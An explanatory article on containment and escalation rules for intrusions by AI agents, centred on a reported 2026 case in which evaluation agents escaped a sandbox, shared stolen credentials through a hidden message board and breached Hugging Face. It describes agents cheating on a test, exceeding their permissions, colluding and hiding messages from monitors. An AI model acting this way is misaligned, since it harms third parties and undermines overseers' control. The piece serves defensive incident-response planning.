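# Pre-approved containment and escalation rules for intrusions by AI agents

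## What containment and escalation mean when the intruder may be an AI agent

Pre-approved containment and escalation rules are decisions that an organisation writes down before a security incident, so that the people on duty can stop a suspected intrusion without first finding out who can authorise it. Such rules are older than AI agents, but agents have made them more urgent. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, call online services and pursue a task over many steps. If an agent starts to read data it should not see, someone must decide whether to stop it, often within minutes and long before anyone can explain what it is doing.

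Containment means stopping an intrusion from spreading before anyone has fully identified or removed its cause. Pre-approved containment authority is written permission that an organisation gives named people or software, before any incident, to take listed containment actions without further approval. An escalation threshold is the signal, or combination of signals, at which a case must pass to someone with more authority or trigger a set action. A default-to-pause rule requires responders to stop suspicious activity if they haven't shown it to be harmless by a deadline.

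### Credentials, alerts and the stages of a response

Computer systems recognise users, programs and AI agents by their credentials, which are passwords, keys and tokens (strings of characters that stand in for a password after login). A system admits an intruder with a valid credential as if it were the rightful holder, so intruders collect credentials that open other systems, a practice called credential harvesting. They can then move from one compromised system to others in the same network or organisation. This is called lateral movement, and each new system may hold credentials for the next. Stolen data leaves through egress, the network traffic that goes out of a controlled environment.

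The *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote for civilian federal agencies, list lateral movement and credential access among the activities that call for a full response. The signs in the logs can be small, such as a user whose credentials do not match the application in use, or one workstation communicating directly with another.

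A security operations team watches for such signs and responds to intrusions. Its on-call responder must answer an urgent alert (a page) at any hour. Some alerts are false positives, triggered by harmless activity, so much of the job is sorting alerts. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines the standard terms for this work. It is the current edition of the main US guidance, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as SP 800-61 Revision 3. An event is any observable occurrence involving computing assets. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, or one that violates or imminently threatens to violate security or acceptable-use policy.

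The previous edition, from 2012, arranged the work in a cycle: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; then a review. Revision 3 spreads the same work over six continuous functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover), because incidents that teams once closed in a day or two now often take weeks or months to recover from. The middle steps still come in the same order. Containment keeps the incident from growing, then eradication removes the malware, the breached accounts and the flaws that let the intruder in, and then recovery restores normal service. Because containment comes first, responders usually have to choose a containment action when they know least about the incident.

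NIST also distinguishes between two actions that people commonly call escalation. Nelson and colleagues use "escalation" for adding resources or changing time frames, and "elevation" for bringing in higher management. If a team escalates an intrusion without elevating it, several analysts may study the intrusion without any of them having permission to stop it.

### Three explanations for one alert

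Suppose the account used by a company's coding agent opens a password store for the first time at two in the morning, then logs in to a second server. This activity has at least three possible explanations.

An outside party's agent may have stolen the account's token. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Such an agent runs on machines the victim does not control, so the victim cannot switch it off or read its instructions. The victim can only take away the stolen token, affected machines and network connections that the agent is using. Only the agent's operator, or a company that supplies its model or computers, can shut down the agent itself, and the victim may not know who they are.

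An incident may also involve no attacker, only the company's own agent exceeding its task. For example, an agent told to repair a failing program might run into a permission error, look for another key and find one. The company has the technical means to stop the agent, and the difficulty is deciding who is allowed to use them: the engineers who run the agent, the department that relies on its output, or the security team. CISA's incident playbook excludes events that seem to result only from unintentional behaviour, so a responder who followed it literally might record this one as a configuration fault. NIST's definition covers it, because a violation of security policy counts as an incident whether or not anyone meant harm. ReversingLabs, a security company, notes that "excessive agency" rose from sixth place in 2025 to third in 2026 in the list of leading risks for language-model applications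 kept by OWASP, a non-profit software-security group. An expert ranking is weak evidence of how often such incidents happen, though.

The remaining possibility is that someone else has hijacked the company's agent by planting instructions in material that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) collects examples. In one, researchers built a web page with hidden text. When OpenAI's Operator, an agent that browses the web for its user, opened the page, the text directed it to fetch the user's email address from a logged-in session and send it to an outside site. In another, which Aim Security discovered and named EchoLeak, a specially worded email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak sensitive data without anyone clicking anything. OWASP records a severity score of 9.3 for that flaw and no compromised customers, so the two cases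 show that such attacks are possible but don't measure how common they are. The company can stop a hijacked agent, as it can an overreaching one, but the planted text remains, and another copy of the agent that opens the same page may do the same thing. Someone also has to find and block the text, which may be on a page the company doesn't own.

Durutlic warns in *From Alert to Containment* that malicious intent and outside manipulation can look identical. She writes for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents and benefits from this worry, but the way alerts work supports her claim. The first alerts typically show an account, a command and a destination, which are the same in all three cases.

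If responders misjudge who is behind an intrusion, their response may not stop it. If they think the agent is overreaching and switch it off, an outsider who holds its token can keep using it. If they suspect an outsider and replace the token, an overreaching agent with permission to fetch its own credentials may fetch the new one. The first containment step should therefore probably be to cut the access itself, whoever is using it, and responders can find the cause afterward.

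### Four intervals between harm and a stop

Security teams commonly report how long they take to detect an intrusion and how long they take to respond. Response time combines different kinds of waiting, so the table uses four finer intervals, with invented times for the coding agent.

| Interval | Starts with | Ends with | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | First harmful act (02:00) | First alert (02:04) | 4 |
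| Interpretation | First alert | Shared view of what it means (02:40) | 36 |
| Authorisation | Shared view | Permission to act (03:25) | 45 |
| Execution | Permission to act | Effective stop (03:50) | 25 |

The on-call responder wakes and calls a colleague, and by 02:40 they agree that this is not a routine job. Neither is authorized to suspend an account that live services depend on. The manager who is authorized answers the phone at 03:25. They withdraw the token within minutes, but a session that was already open keeps working until 03:50, when execution ends and the harm stops.

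Interpretation and authorisation together make up procedural delay, which here accounts for 81 of the 110 minutes. Pre-approved authority removes the 45 minutes of authorisation for any action on the list. A good escalation threshold also shortens the 36 minutes of interpretation, because the two responders need to agree only that the signals match the rule, not on what caused them. Neither measure shortens detection. Execution gets shorter only if someone has tested the action beforehand and noticed that open sessions continue after the token stops working.

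The division makes it possible to test the claim that intrusions by agents succeed more because of slow procedure than because of missed detection. For the claim to hold, procedural delay must be longer than detection, and the damage that mattered must occur during that delay. If the coding agent had copied everything of value by 02:03, better rules for the next 81 minutes would have saved nothing.

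Measuring the intervals is harder than defining them. Investigators usually identify when the first harmful act occurred only afterwards. No timestamp marks when the team reached a shared view, so investigators must reconstruct that moment from chat messages and call records. They also know the outcome, which makes an early alert look clearer than it did to the person who received it, so any finding that "the team knew at 02:04" deserves some suspicion.

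### What published guidance settles in advance

In Revision 3, Nelson and colleagues expect an incident response policy to state which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment, and they recommend giving everyone involved in the response the authority their role requires. Responders may also choose containment actions more easily and quickly if criteria are set in advance. These could include how critical the asset is, how far the activity has progressed, and how long the measure will last, since an emergency workaround for a few hours is a less serious decision than a permanent change.

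Revision 3 recommends that incident handlers be able to select and carry out containment by hand. It only suggests that organisations consider letting security software perform some containment automatically, or giving outside providers the authority to perform it. Leadership may keep the decision on high-impact actions such as shutting down a critical service. NIST no longer tries to fill in the details, on the ground that they change too often and vary too much for one fixed publication. An organisation could therefore follow Revision 3 faithfully and still be unable to suspend an agent without approval from a director who may be asleep at the time.

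The CISA playbooks date from November 2021 and are based on the 2012 edition of NIST's guidance, though Revision 3, which replaced that edition, still refers readers to them as examples. They tell agencies to develop and test courses of action for containment during preparation, and to have procedures for ruling out authorised activity, such as an administrator using remote tools to install updates. But because some adversaries watch the defenders and change methods, CISA advises building as complete a picture as possible before acting, while weighing the risk of letting the intruder stay. The playbook applies to confirmed malicious activity that has become a major incident or that nobody can yet reasonably rule out as one. Including activity that might be a major incident is a sensible way to handle uncertainty about scale, but requiring confirmed malice is less helpful with an AI agent,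 since one that merely oversteps its task has no malice to confirm.

Guidance specific to AI comes closer to naming the person who acts. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), includes defining roles, authorities and decision thresholds in the preparation phase. Its sample table of duties makes the incident commander accountable for taking a model offline and an AI engineer responsible for doing it. The table lists legal and compliance staff as "consulted" on that step but only "informed" when the team declares an incident. Read literally, this means a team could declare an incident at night without legal input, then have to wait for a lawyer before taking the model offline. CoSAI offers the table as an example to adapt, and the obvious change is to consult the lawyers when writing the rule.

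OWASP intends its guide to complement existing procedures. It urges organisations to update their plans with questions such as how to contain an incident in which the AI system itself takes the harmful actions.

### What an agent changes

Intruders used valid credentials long before AI, and CISA already advises agencies to record normal activity so that they can spot a stolen account by its unusual behavior. Unusual behavior is harder to recognize in an AI agent's account. The agent's ordinary work includes running commands and calling many services, and because a language model's output varies from run to run, two legitimate attempts at the same task can involve different steps. Opening a password store immediately after login looks wrong for an accountant's account but might be legitimate for a coding agent's.

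Waiting is riskier when the intruder is an AI agent, because an agent can issue its next command as soon as the last one returns, without stopping to read, type or rest. People who advise studying an intruder before acting assume that defenders can safely wait, but Nelson and colleagues already call deliberate delay dangerous because the attacker may gain further access or compromise other systems. During the same 45-minute wait for authorisation, an agent can take many more steps than a human intruder could.

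An operator can also run many copies of an agent at once, each with its own session. Stopping the copy that triggered the alert leaves the others running, so a permission that covers "the agent" must specify whether this means one copy, every copy, or the credential they share.

Agents also run at all hours. A login at three in the morning used to be a warning in itself, but it no longer is at a company whose own agents run overnight. The people who can authorise a stop may be asleep or away, so an approval that takes five minutes on a Tuesday morning may take hours on a Saturday night.

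Detection can be a weak point as well as procedure. CoSAI recounts a case from the April 2026 system card (a developer's published safety report) for Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. A researcher was in a park when he learned that the model he was evaluating had broken out of its container. He found out from an unexpected email, not from an alert at his terminal. Rules about who may act would not have helped him until that email arrived.

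A company has some advantages in containing its own agents. It can log their prompts and tool use, whereas it cannot log a human intruder's thoughts, and it can pause an agent without locking an employee out of work. But Durutlic argues that containing an agent is rarely as simple as turning it off, because the business has to keep running. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that frameworks such as SP 800-61 do not adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. It warns that organisations that cannot tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than they need to. A rule written in advance can limit unnecessary suspensions if it lists small actions that a tired responder can take on suspicion and reserves shutting down whole systems for stronger evidence.

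## Warnings that were seen but not acted on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment built to confine them and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies later published timelines, so readers can compare what people at each company knew on a given day with what they decided to do. Some people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble more than six weeks before the break-in.

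The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes (isolated computers) and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach Artifactory, a service inside OpenAI's research network that supplied software packages and could fetch files from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and agents that were stuck went looking for the answers elsewhere. Hugging Face reached the same conclusion, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

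### Late May: one team notices

The agents first misused Artifactory without breaking into anything. On May 12, an agent in a training run lacked a file that its task required, so it left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and left their own. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but it had given them shared Artifactory credentials for installing software, and those credentials also let them read and write each other's notes.

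On May 26, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on tips from the board. The same day, other agents got online by a different route and found six publicly exposed Hugging Face tokens. They used these to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a web traffic relay there. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July intrusion, but agents were already using other people's credentials on Hugging Face.

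At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI observed instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or describe what it did next. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an OpenAI blog post that accompanied the technical report on August 26, adds that the leaders responsible for a later incident, on July 5, did not know the board existed.

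Of the four intervals, detection had ended by late May, because someone had seen both the messages and the internet access. The 40 days from May 26 to July 5 fall mostly in the interpretation interval, because OpenAI's staff had not yet agreed on what the signals meant. The team may have seen very little, though. OpenAI refers to "an agent" on the board, and staff could easily have mistaken one agent writing odd files during a training run for a bug.

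During those weeks, OpenAI was still training the research model that later drove most of the intrusion. The agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been in training while the first board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply as the run went on. OpenAI believes that agents received rewards in training after communicating this way and so became more likely to do it again.

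OpenAI can't show that a stop in May would have produced a better-behaved model. But if its explanation is right, the delay gave the intruder extra time and also helped make it more capable. A company whose agents are still learning therefore has an additional reason to act early, one that doesn't apply when the intruder is a person with a stolen password.

### June 27: an alert with an innocent explanation

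On June 26, at 20:15 UTC, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep inside the research network. Intruders often run a port sweep, which searches many machines for services that accept connections, before trying to move to other machines.

The alert came between 4 and 28 hours after the agents gained administrator access. The range is wide because OpenAI gives no time of day for the alert. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that the evaluation was using Artifactory as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

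The responders investigated the alert and correctly traced the activity to an authorised test of hacking ability. Such a test can be expected to generate traffic that looks like hacking, and under CISA's playbook, responders should rule out authorised activity. However, the authorisation covered only attacks on the test's assigned targets, and Artifactory was not one of them. The responders seem to have judged the activity acceptable because they knew who was behind it.

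The eight days from June 27 to July 5 therefore also count as time spent on interpretation rather than authorisation. The decisive event was a judgement by on-call staff about whether to stop something, but authorisation begins only once responders agree that something is wrong. Nothing in OpenAI's account indicates that anyone asked for permission on June 27 and had to wait for it.

Who had the authority to stop the run may still have influenced the on-call staff's answer. OpenAI says that they "advised", which could mean that the researchers running the evaluation made the final decision. A responder who can only recommend a stop has a reason to recommend one less often, especially if stopping would throw away expensive work. After the incident, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run, so the earlier rules were presumably not clear enough. This evidence is indirect and doesn't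 show what the people on duty that day believed they could do.

Hindsight also makes the alert look more obvious than it was. OpenAI has not published how many port-sweep alerts its cyber evaluations normally set off. If the team saw several a week, all harmless, treating one more as routine was an understandable mistake. If such sweeps were rare, the decision is much harder to defend. The discovery of the message board and the stepping stone counts against the team in either case, because those findings were specific to this run and not general features of port sweeps.

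A stop on June 27 would have come before some of the damage to OpenAI's own systems. The first known case of agents running commands through software they had added to Artifactory was at 04:55 UTC on June 29. It is less certain that a stop would also have protected Hugging Face, given the events of the next week.

### July 5: the outage that led to a stop

The agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it became unavailable late on July 4. On July 5 OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, and responders restoring the service found unusual activity and opened a security incident. They discovered an unauthorised administrator account, repositories that should not have existed, and software that had been added and could run commands.

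OpenAI acted quickly this time. According to its chronology, the incident opened at 19:50 UTC on the Sunday of a US holiday weekend. The company took the compromised service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 the next morning, less than five and a half hours later. If its responders had lacked permission to act, or had been unable to reach anyone who could give it, the response would probably have been slower.

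The two decisions seem to have differed because the evidence looked different, even though the same agents had caused both incidents. On June 27 responders saw aggressive behavior in an evaluation, which is normal for evaluations of that kind. On July 5 they saw a broken server with an intruder's account on it, a problem security teams have long experience handling.

Horatau (2026), writing from a security engineer's perspective in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, similarly points out that the outage prompted a real investigation when the alert a week earlier had not. The outage was also partly luck, because agents that had used Artifactory less heavily might have kept their administrator access for longer without anyone noticing.

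The July 5 responders repaired the server without learning why it had been attacked. The people leading the response did not know about the message board, although colleagues had identified it on June 27 and another team had seen agents using it in May. Rebuilding Artifactory erased the board as a side effect. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7. Agents were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on July 8 and had a new message board by that afternoon.

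OpenAI stopped the activity on July 5, but it resumed within three days by a new route. Stopping it on June 27 would therefore probably have helped Hugging Face only if the responders had also treated the agents' behaviour as the problem and kept the evaluations off until they had dealt with it. The earlier signals contained the information they needed to do that, so the failure to connect them had serious consequences.

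In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident. The blog post's wording is the more useful admission, because almost any signal could in principle have led to a response.

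### July 8 to July 19: eleven days without an alert

Up to this point, the case fits the claim that slow procedure matters more than missed detection. The next eleven days don't fit it, because OpenAI reports no alerts between the agents' return to the internet early on July 8 and 12:03 UTC on July 19.

On July 9 two of the agents separately gained full control of the machines that hosted their sandboxes. One then tried to reach the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it found a way around them through Artifactory. The system that blocked the attempt must have been able to record it, but OpenAI doesn't report that the block alerted anyone. The same day, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset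 and posted them to the board.

The intrusion into Hugging Face took place from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI's next alert came nearly six days after the last recorded attacker action there. No rule about who may stop an agent could have helped OpenAI's on-call responders that weekend, because nothing had alerted them.

Chain-of-thought monitoring might have caught the agents' activity early. It uses software to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions, and to flag signs of misconduct. The agents' reasoning was often explicit. One wrote that the activity was "arguably unauthorized" while continuing to plan it. OpenAI was already running such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It now says that its current monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than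 a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is the best evidence for blaming detection, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI tested the monitoring after the fact, and during its investigation it improved the monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. The monitors may do less well on behaviour their designers haven't studied. OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion, which supports the safeguards it has just introduced. Its statements about the May sighting and the June alert are easier to believe because they reflect badly on it.

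Paging the security team would not by itself have stopped the run either. On June 27 a tool raised an alert, responders examined it and the run continued. If a monitor had shown them an agent discussing unauthorised access, they would have had much better evidence than the port sweep gave them, and the result would probably have been different. But OpenAI claims only that the team would have been paged. The company seems to recognise that a page may not be enough, since it has added deadlines for responders' decisions alongside the new alerts.

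Agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 UTC on July 11, so the promised margin of "more than a day" would have put the page at early July 10 at the latest. But the agents had taken over the application on Modal on the morning of July 9, so the page would have been too late for Modal's customer unless it came well before that deadline.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

Hugging Face did not know about OpenAI's earlier alerts, and the agents arrived with valid user credentials. The times in the following table come from OpenAI's technical report, except for three (19:53 and 22:43 on July 11, and 14:14 on July 13). Those three come from *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account by the IT company noze of the detailed chronology that Hugging Face released on July 27. In the table, a worker is a machine that processes datasets for Hugging Face's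 users, and a cluster is a group of machines that share one control system.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday July 11, 04:38 | A worker returns internal secrets to the agents |
| 16:07 | First command by an agent on a worker |
| 19:53 | Full control of one of the underlying machines |
| 22:43 | One stolen credential gives administrator access to several clusters |
| Sunday July 12, 17:28 | A private 731 MB dataset reaches OpenAI's environment |
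| Monday July 13, 00:50 | Agents download private source code |
| 14:14 | Last recorded attacker action |

According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single worker to having administrative access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours. By noze's timeline, the most important step took less than seven hours. The credential that gave the agents access to several clusters at once had such broad permissions only because of a configuration mistake.

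Investigators recovered about 17,600 attacker actions, dating from 02:28 UTC on July 9 to July 13, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters of related activity. The daily totals that noze lists are 3,779 on July 9, when the agents were mostly building their base outside Hugging Face, then 1,135, 7,677, 3,892 and 1,130 over the next four days. On July 11, the busiest day, the agents averaged one action every eleven seconds.

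No human could follow activity at that rate as it happened, but the steps that mattered to defenders were hours apart. If a responder had been paged soon after 16:07 on Saturday and had isolated the affected workers by 17:00, that would have been nearly three hours before the agents controlled an underlying machine and almost six before they had administrator access to several clusters. The dataset and the source code in the table had not yet left Hugging Face. Some cloud credentials were already on the agents' message board, so the responder would also have had to revoke those.

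Whether anyone could have received such a page depends on when Hugging Face's systems first produced a usable signal. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, says that the company uses a language model to sort security alerts and that correlating several signals revealed the compromise. The disclosure gives no time for the first signal, the first page to a responder or the start of containment. According to noze, several layers of Hugging Face's defences produced signals, including the system that collects and analyses its logs, but the alerts were not raised to the right severity, and nobody connected them while the attack was running.

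These two descriptions are not quite consistent, since one credits correlation with finding the intrusion and the other blames a lack of it. Both can be true if the correlation came late. noze also reports that the agents' last action came after the security team had cut network access, so Hugging Face must have recognised the intrusion before it was over. In its disclosure, dated Thursday July 16, the company says it detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week". Taken literally, that points to Monday July 13, about two days after the agents first obtained secrets, but it would be unwise to calculate a precise delay from an informal phrase in a blog post.

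Hugging Face says it has improved its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It would have had little reason to make this change if weekend alerts had already reached people quickly. The change, together with noze's account that the severity was not raised, suggests that much of the weekend's delay came after the first signals, in interpreting them and possibly before anyone had looked at them.

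Part of the trouble was that the intrusion was hard to detect. The agents sent commands and collected results through public services, including datasets on Hugging Face itself, so the traffic went to addresses with good reputations. They also encoded what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after reproducing the encoding key. A responder paged on Saturday evening could have seen that something was running on the workers, but not much of what it was stealing.

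The investigators then lost some time because the commercial language models they first asked to analyse the attacker's log unexpectedly refused. The log was full of attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to an open model, GLM 5.2, on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that it says would usually take days. It doesn't say how long the refusals delayed the analysis. The refusals affected its understanding of the attack, but there is no sign that they delayed the decision to cut network access.

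### July 19: from alert to stop

OpenAI's agents had meanwhile turned back to the company's own network. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests associated with Artifactory's accounts. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes later.

Much of the damage to OpenAI's research network happened between those two times. By 14:43 agents had used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the company's central store, including the credentials of the monitoring tool's sensors. At 15:59 they gained full control of an underlying machine. At 16:48 they created an Artifactory administrator account, which responders did not delete until 00:55 the next day. At 17:34, three minutes before responders began to stop the runs, one agent solved the test task it had been given.

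This is the clearest example of harm done after a successful alert, and the only instance where OpenAI gives precise times for both an alert and the first steps to stop the agents. It doesn't give the times in between, so outsiders can't tell how long responders spent interpreting what they saw, waiting for permission and stopping the agents. OpenAI writes that it stopped the evaluations shortly after investigating the alert, which suggests that interpretation took the most time. Stopping the agents was probably slow as well. OpenAI is now building tools that let responders find and halt evaluations across the company by type, which suggests that they had no single command for this on July 19.

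The timing of the alert may have affected OpenAI's response. It came just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and the earlier alerts, on June 27 and July 5, also came on weekends. OpenAI does not say that staffing slowed its response, and its quick response on July 5 shows that it could act on a Sunday. Still, the agents' most damaging activity at both companies fell largely outside normal working hours, so any rule for stopping them has to work outside those hours too.

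### Where the time went

The delays can be assigned to the four intervals, but OpenAI and Hugging Face have published enough to separate only some of them.

| Period | Length | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 26 to July 5: a team's sighting does not reach incident leaders | 40 days | Interpretation |
| OpenAI, June 26 to 27: administrator access to port-sweep alert | 4 to 28 hours | Detection |
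| OpenAI, June 27 to July 5: responders explain the alert and let the run continue | 8 days | Interpretation |
| OpenAI, July 5 to 6: incident opened to service rebuilt | Under 5.5 hours | Mainly execution |
| OpenAI, July 8 to 19: renewed internet access to next alert | 11.5 days | Detection |
| Hugging Face, July 11 to 13: first secrets taken to last action | 58 hours | Detection and interpretation, split unknown |
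| OpenAI, July 19: alert to first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes | Interpretation, authorisation and execution, split unknown |

No row in the table consists of authorisation alone. Responders may have spent some of the time on July 19, and some of the weekend at Hugging Face, finding someone who could approve a stop. But neither company describes a responder who knew that the agents had to be stopped and was waiting for permission.

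### How far "procedure, not detection" holds

At OpenAI, the procedural delay was longer than the detection delay if one counts from May, with 40 days of interpretation compared with eleven and a half days when no alert fired. But the claim also requires the damage to fall within the procedural delay, and all of the harm to Hugging Face took place while OpenAI had no alert to respond to. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems on July 19 did come after an alert.

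It is plausible but unproven that warnings at Hugging Face were seen but not acted on. If noze's account is accurate, the signals existed while the attack was running and nobody raised their severity in time. That would be a procedural failure during which serious damage occurred. It is unclear when the first of those signals appeared. A first signal at 17:00 on Saturday would strongly support the claim, but if none appeared until Monday morning, detection had failed for most of the attack.

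Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* suggests that the biggest lesson from these events is how little defenders can see of agents' actions. This is a fair description of July 8 to July 19 at OpenAI and of the encoded traffic at Hugging Face, but not of May or June, when OpenAI's staff could see agents doing things they should not have been doing.

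Horatau treats the whole incident as an operational failure and stresses the sandbox's design more than detection or procedure. OpenAI placed agents trained to find vulnerabilities next to a shared service with internet access, and many of them used the same credential for it. With a better-designed sandbox, there might have been nothing to detect. He is probably right that this design was the root cause. The response still matters because, as he also argues, designers should assume a sandbox will eventually fail, and monitoring and a prompt stop are the defenses left when it does.

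Detection and procedure are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. The eleven days without an alert count as missed detection, but they followed a decision to restart the evaluations. By July 7, people at OpenAI had seen agents communicating through Artifactory, reaching the internet and taking over an administrator account. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI already used elsewhere, was missing partly because no one had put these signals together. Someone who knew about all three could have required it before the evaluations restarted.

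On that reading, failing to interpret the warnings of May and June contributed to missing the intrusion in July. This seems the most convincing form of the claim, though it rests on a guess about what a better-informed leader would have done. It is also narrower than the slogan, because it concerns how responders judge and share what they see and has little to do with how fast they get permission.

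On June 27 the on-call staff had an alert, a correct account of its source, and evidence that agents were using a shared service to reach other systems. Wider permission to stop evaluations might have changed nothing, because the staff did not think this one needed stopping. They lacked a written rule that made those findings grounds for a stop, regardless of whose test had produced them.

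## Turning several weak signals into an escalation threshold

The kind of rule OpenAI's on-call staff lacked on June 27 is hard to write because few of an intruding agent's actions look alarming on their own. Akamai, which sells network security, breaks the Hugging Face intrusion into seven steps, such as harvesting credentials from a running program's settings and joining the internal network with a stolen key. It says none of them would have stood out in a security test report from 2015. A useful rule therefore has to cover combinations of signals, and the security team must decide beforehand how much each signal counts.

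### Six signals and their innocent explanations

| Signal | What the logs show | A common innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Data outside the task | Queries or downloads from folders, tables or repositories the task doesn't mention | The task was vague, or the agent is looking for documentation |
| Credential reads across systems | One account opens keys for several services in a short time | A job that installs software needs all of them |
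| Sign-ins to new hosts | An account's first login to a machine | The company added a server or moved the job |
| Attempts to pass a network boundary | Blocked connections, or outside requests sent through an internal service | An installer is checking for updates |
| Contact between agents meant to be separate | One agent's session reads text that another agent left in a shared place | An agent left notes for itself |
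| Use of a decoy credential | A login attempt with a key that no real job uses | A security scanner or a curious employee tried the key |

Ordinary coding agents produce several of these signals. The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* describes a study by Sophos, a security company, of a week of alerts from Windows machines in June 2026. Agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex set off rules meant for human intruders when they decrypted passwords saved in browsers and listed the contents of Windows' credential store during normal work. The study covers only that week and one company's customers, so it shows that such false positives happen but not what share of alerts they make up.

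Using a credential is usually stronger evidence than reading one. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* recounts a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. A user asked a model for earnings figures, and the model searched for exposed API keys (credentials for online services) and used them without permission. An agent might come across a key while reading configuration files, but it has few innocent reasons to log in with one that nobody gave it. The same distinction helps in judging whether an agent is seeking data outside its task. On May 13 an OpenAI agent searched Hugging Face for a file its task required, so the search alone would have looked legitimate, but the agent used a stranger's exposed token to do it.

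A single login to a new machine means little, and the number of machines involved is more informative. Around midnight on July 11, an agent inside Hugging Face used a stolen credential to list about 54 groups of machines it might be able to reach. The following evening, agents connected an outside computer to the company's private network. A login from an unfamiliar machine is harder to explain as routine maintenance than a login to one.

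Blocked attempts to cross a network boundary are a useful signal because they can come before any damage. OpenAI's chronology lists three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory at 12:56 UTC on July 6. Agents got through about 35 hours later. However, persistence alone doesn't distinguish an intruder from a helpful agent. Sophos describes OpenAI's Codex trying to download and run a Python installer, and notes that agents whose commands fail try other tools until something works, much as human attackers do. The destination is more informative than the number of retries, because coding agents normally connect to public software libraries but not to relays that hide the real destination.

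OpenAI's agents switched from leaving notes in files in May to putting messages in folder names in July. In training they also hid messages in web addresses. A rule that searches for one format will miss messages in another, so it is better to check whether one agent's session has read what another wrote. Even that may have begun innocently, since OpenAI found that agents often wrote the first note as a memory aid, and others then came across it and realised they could collaborate in the same place.

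A decoy credential is a fake key that defenders plant where someone hunting for credentials will find it. No legitimate job needs it, so a login attempt with it has very few innocent explanations. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires", which may include decoy credentials, to its research systems, but it hasn't published any results. A decoy has to look real to the agent, and an agent that already has a working key may never try it.

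Sysdig, another security vendor, argues that an agent's past behaviour is a poor guide to what is normal because its work changes with every prompt. It is better to compare the agent's actions with its current task, so the log should record what someone asked the agent to do as well as what it did.

### How the signals combine

Bayes' rule gives a way to add up evidence of this kind. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that a run is harmful before anyone has seen a signal. "Harmful" here means that the agent is acting outside its authority and will do damage if it continues. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how often the signal appears in harmful runs divided by how often it appears in harmless ones. The odds after seeing the signals, called the posterior odds, are then:

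posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of signal 1 × ratio of signal 2 × …

To turn odds into a probability, divide the odds by one plus the odds. The following numbers are invented. Suppose 1 run in 10,000 is harmful, so the prior odds are 1 to 9,999, and that past tests produced these rates:

| Signal | Share of harmful runs | Share of harmless runs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data outside the task | 60% | 3% | 20 |
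| Credential reads across systems | 50% | 1% | 50 |
| Sign-in to a new host | 60% | 2% | 30 |

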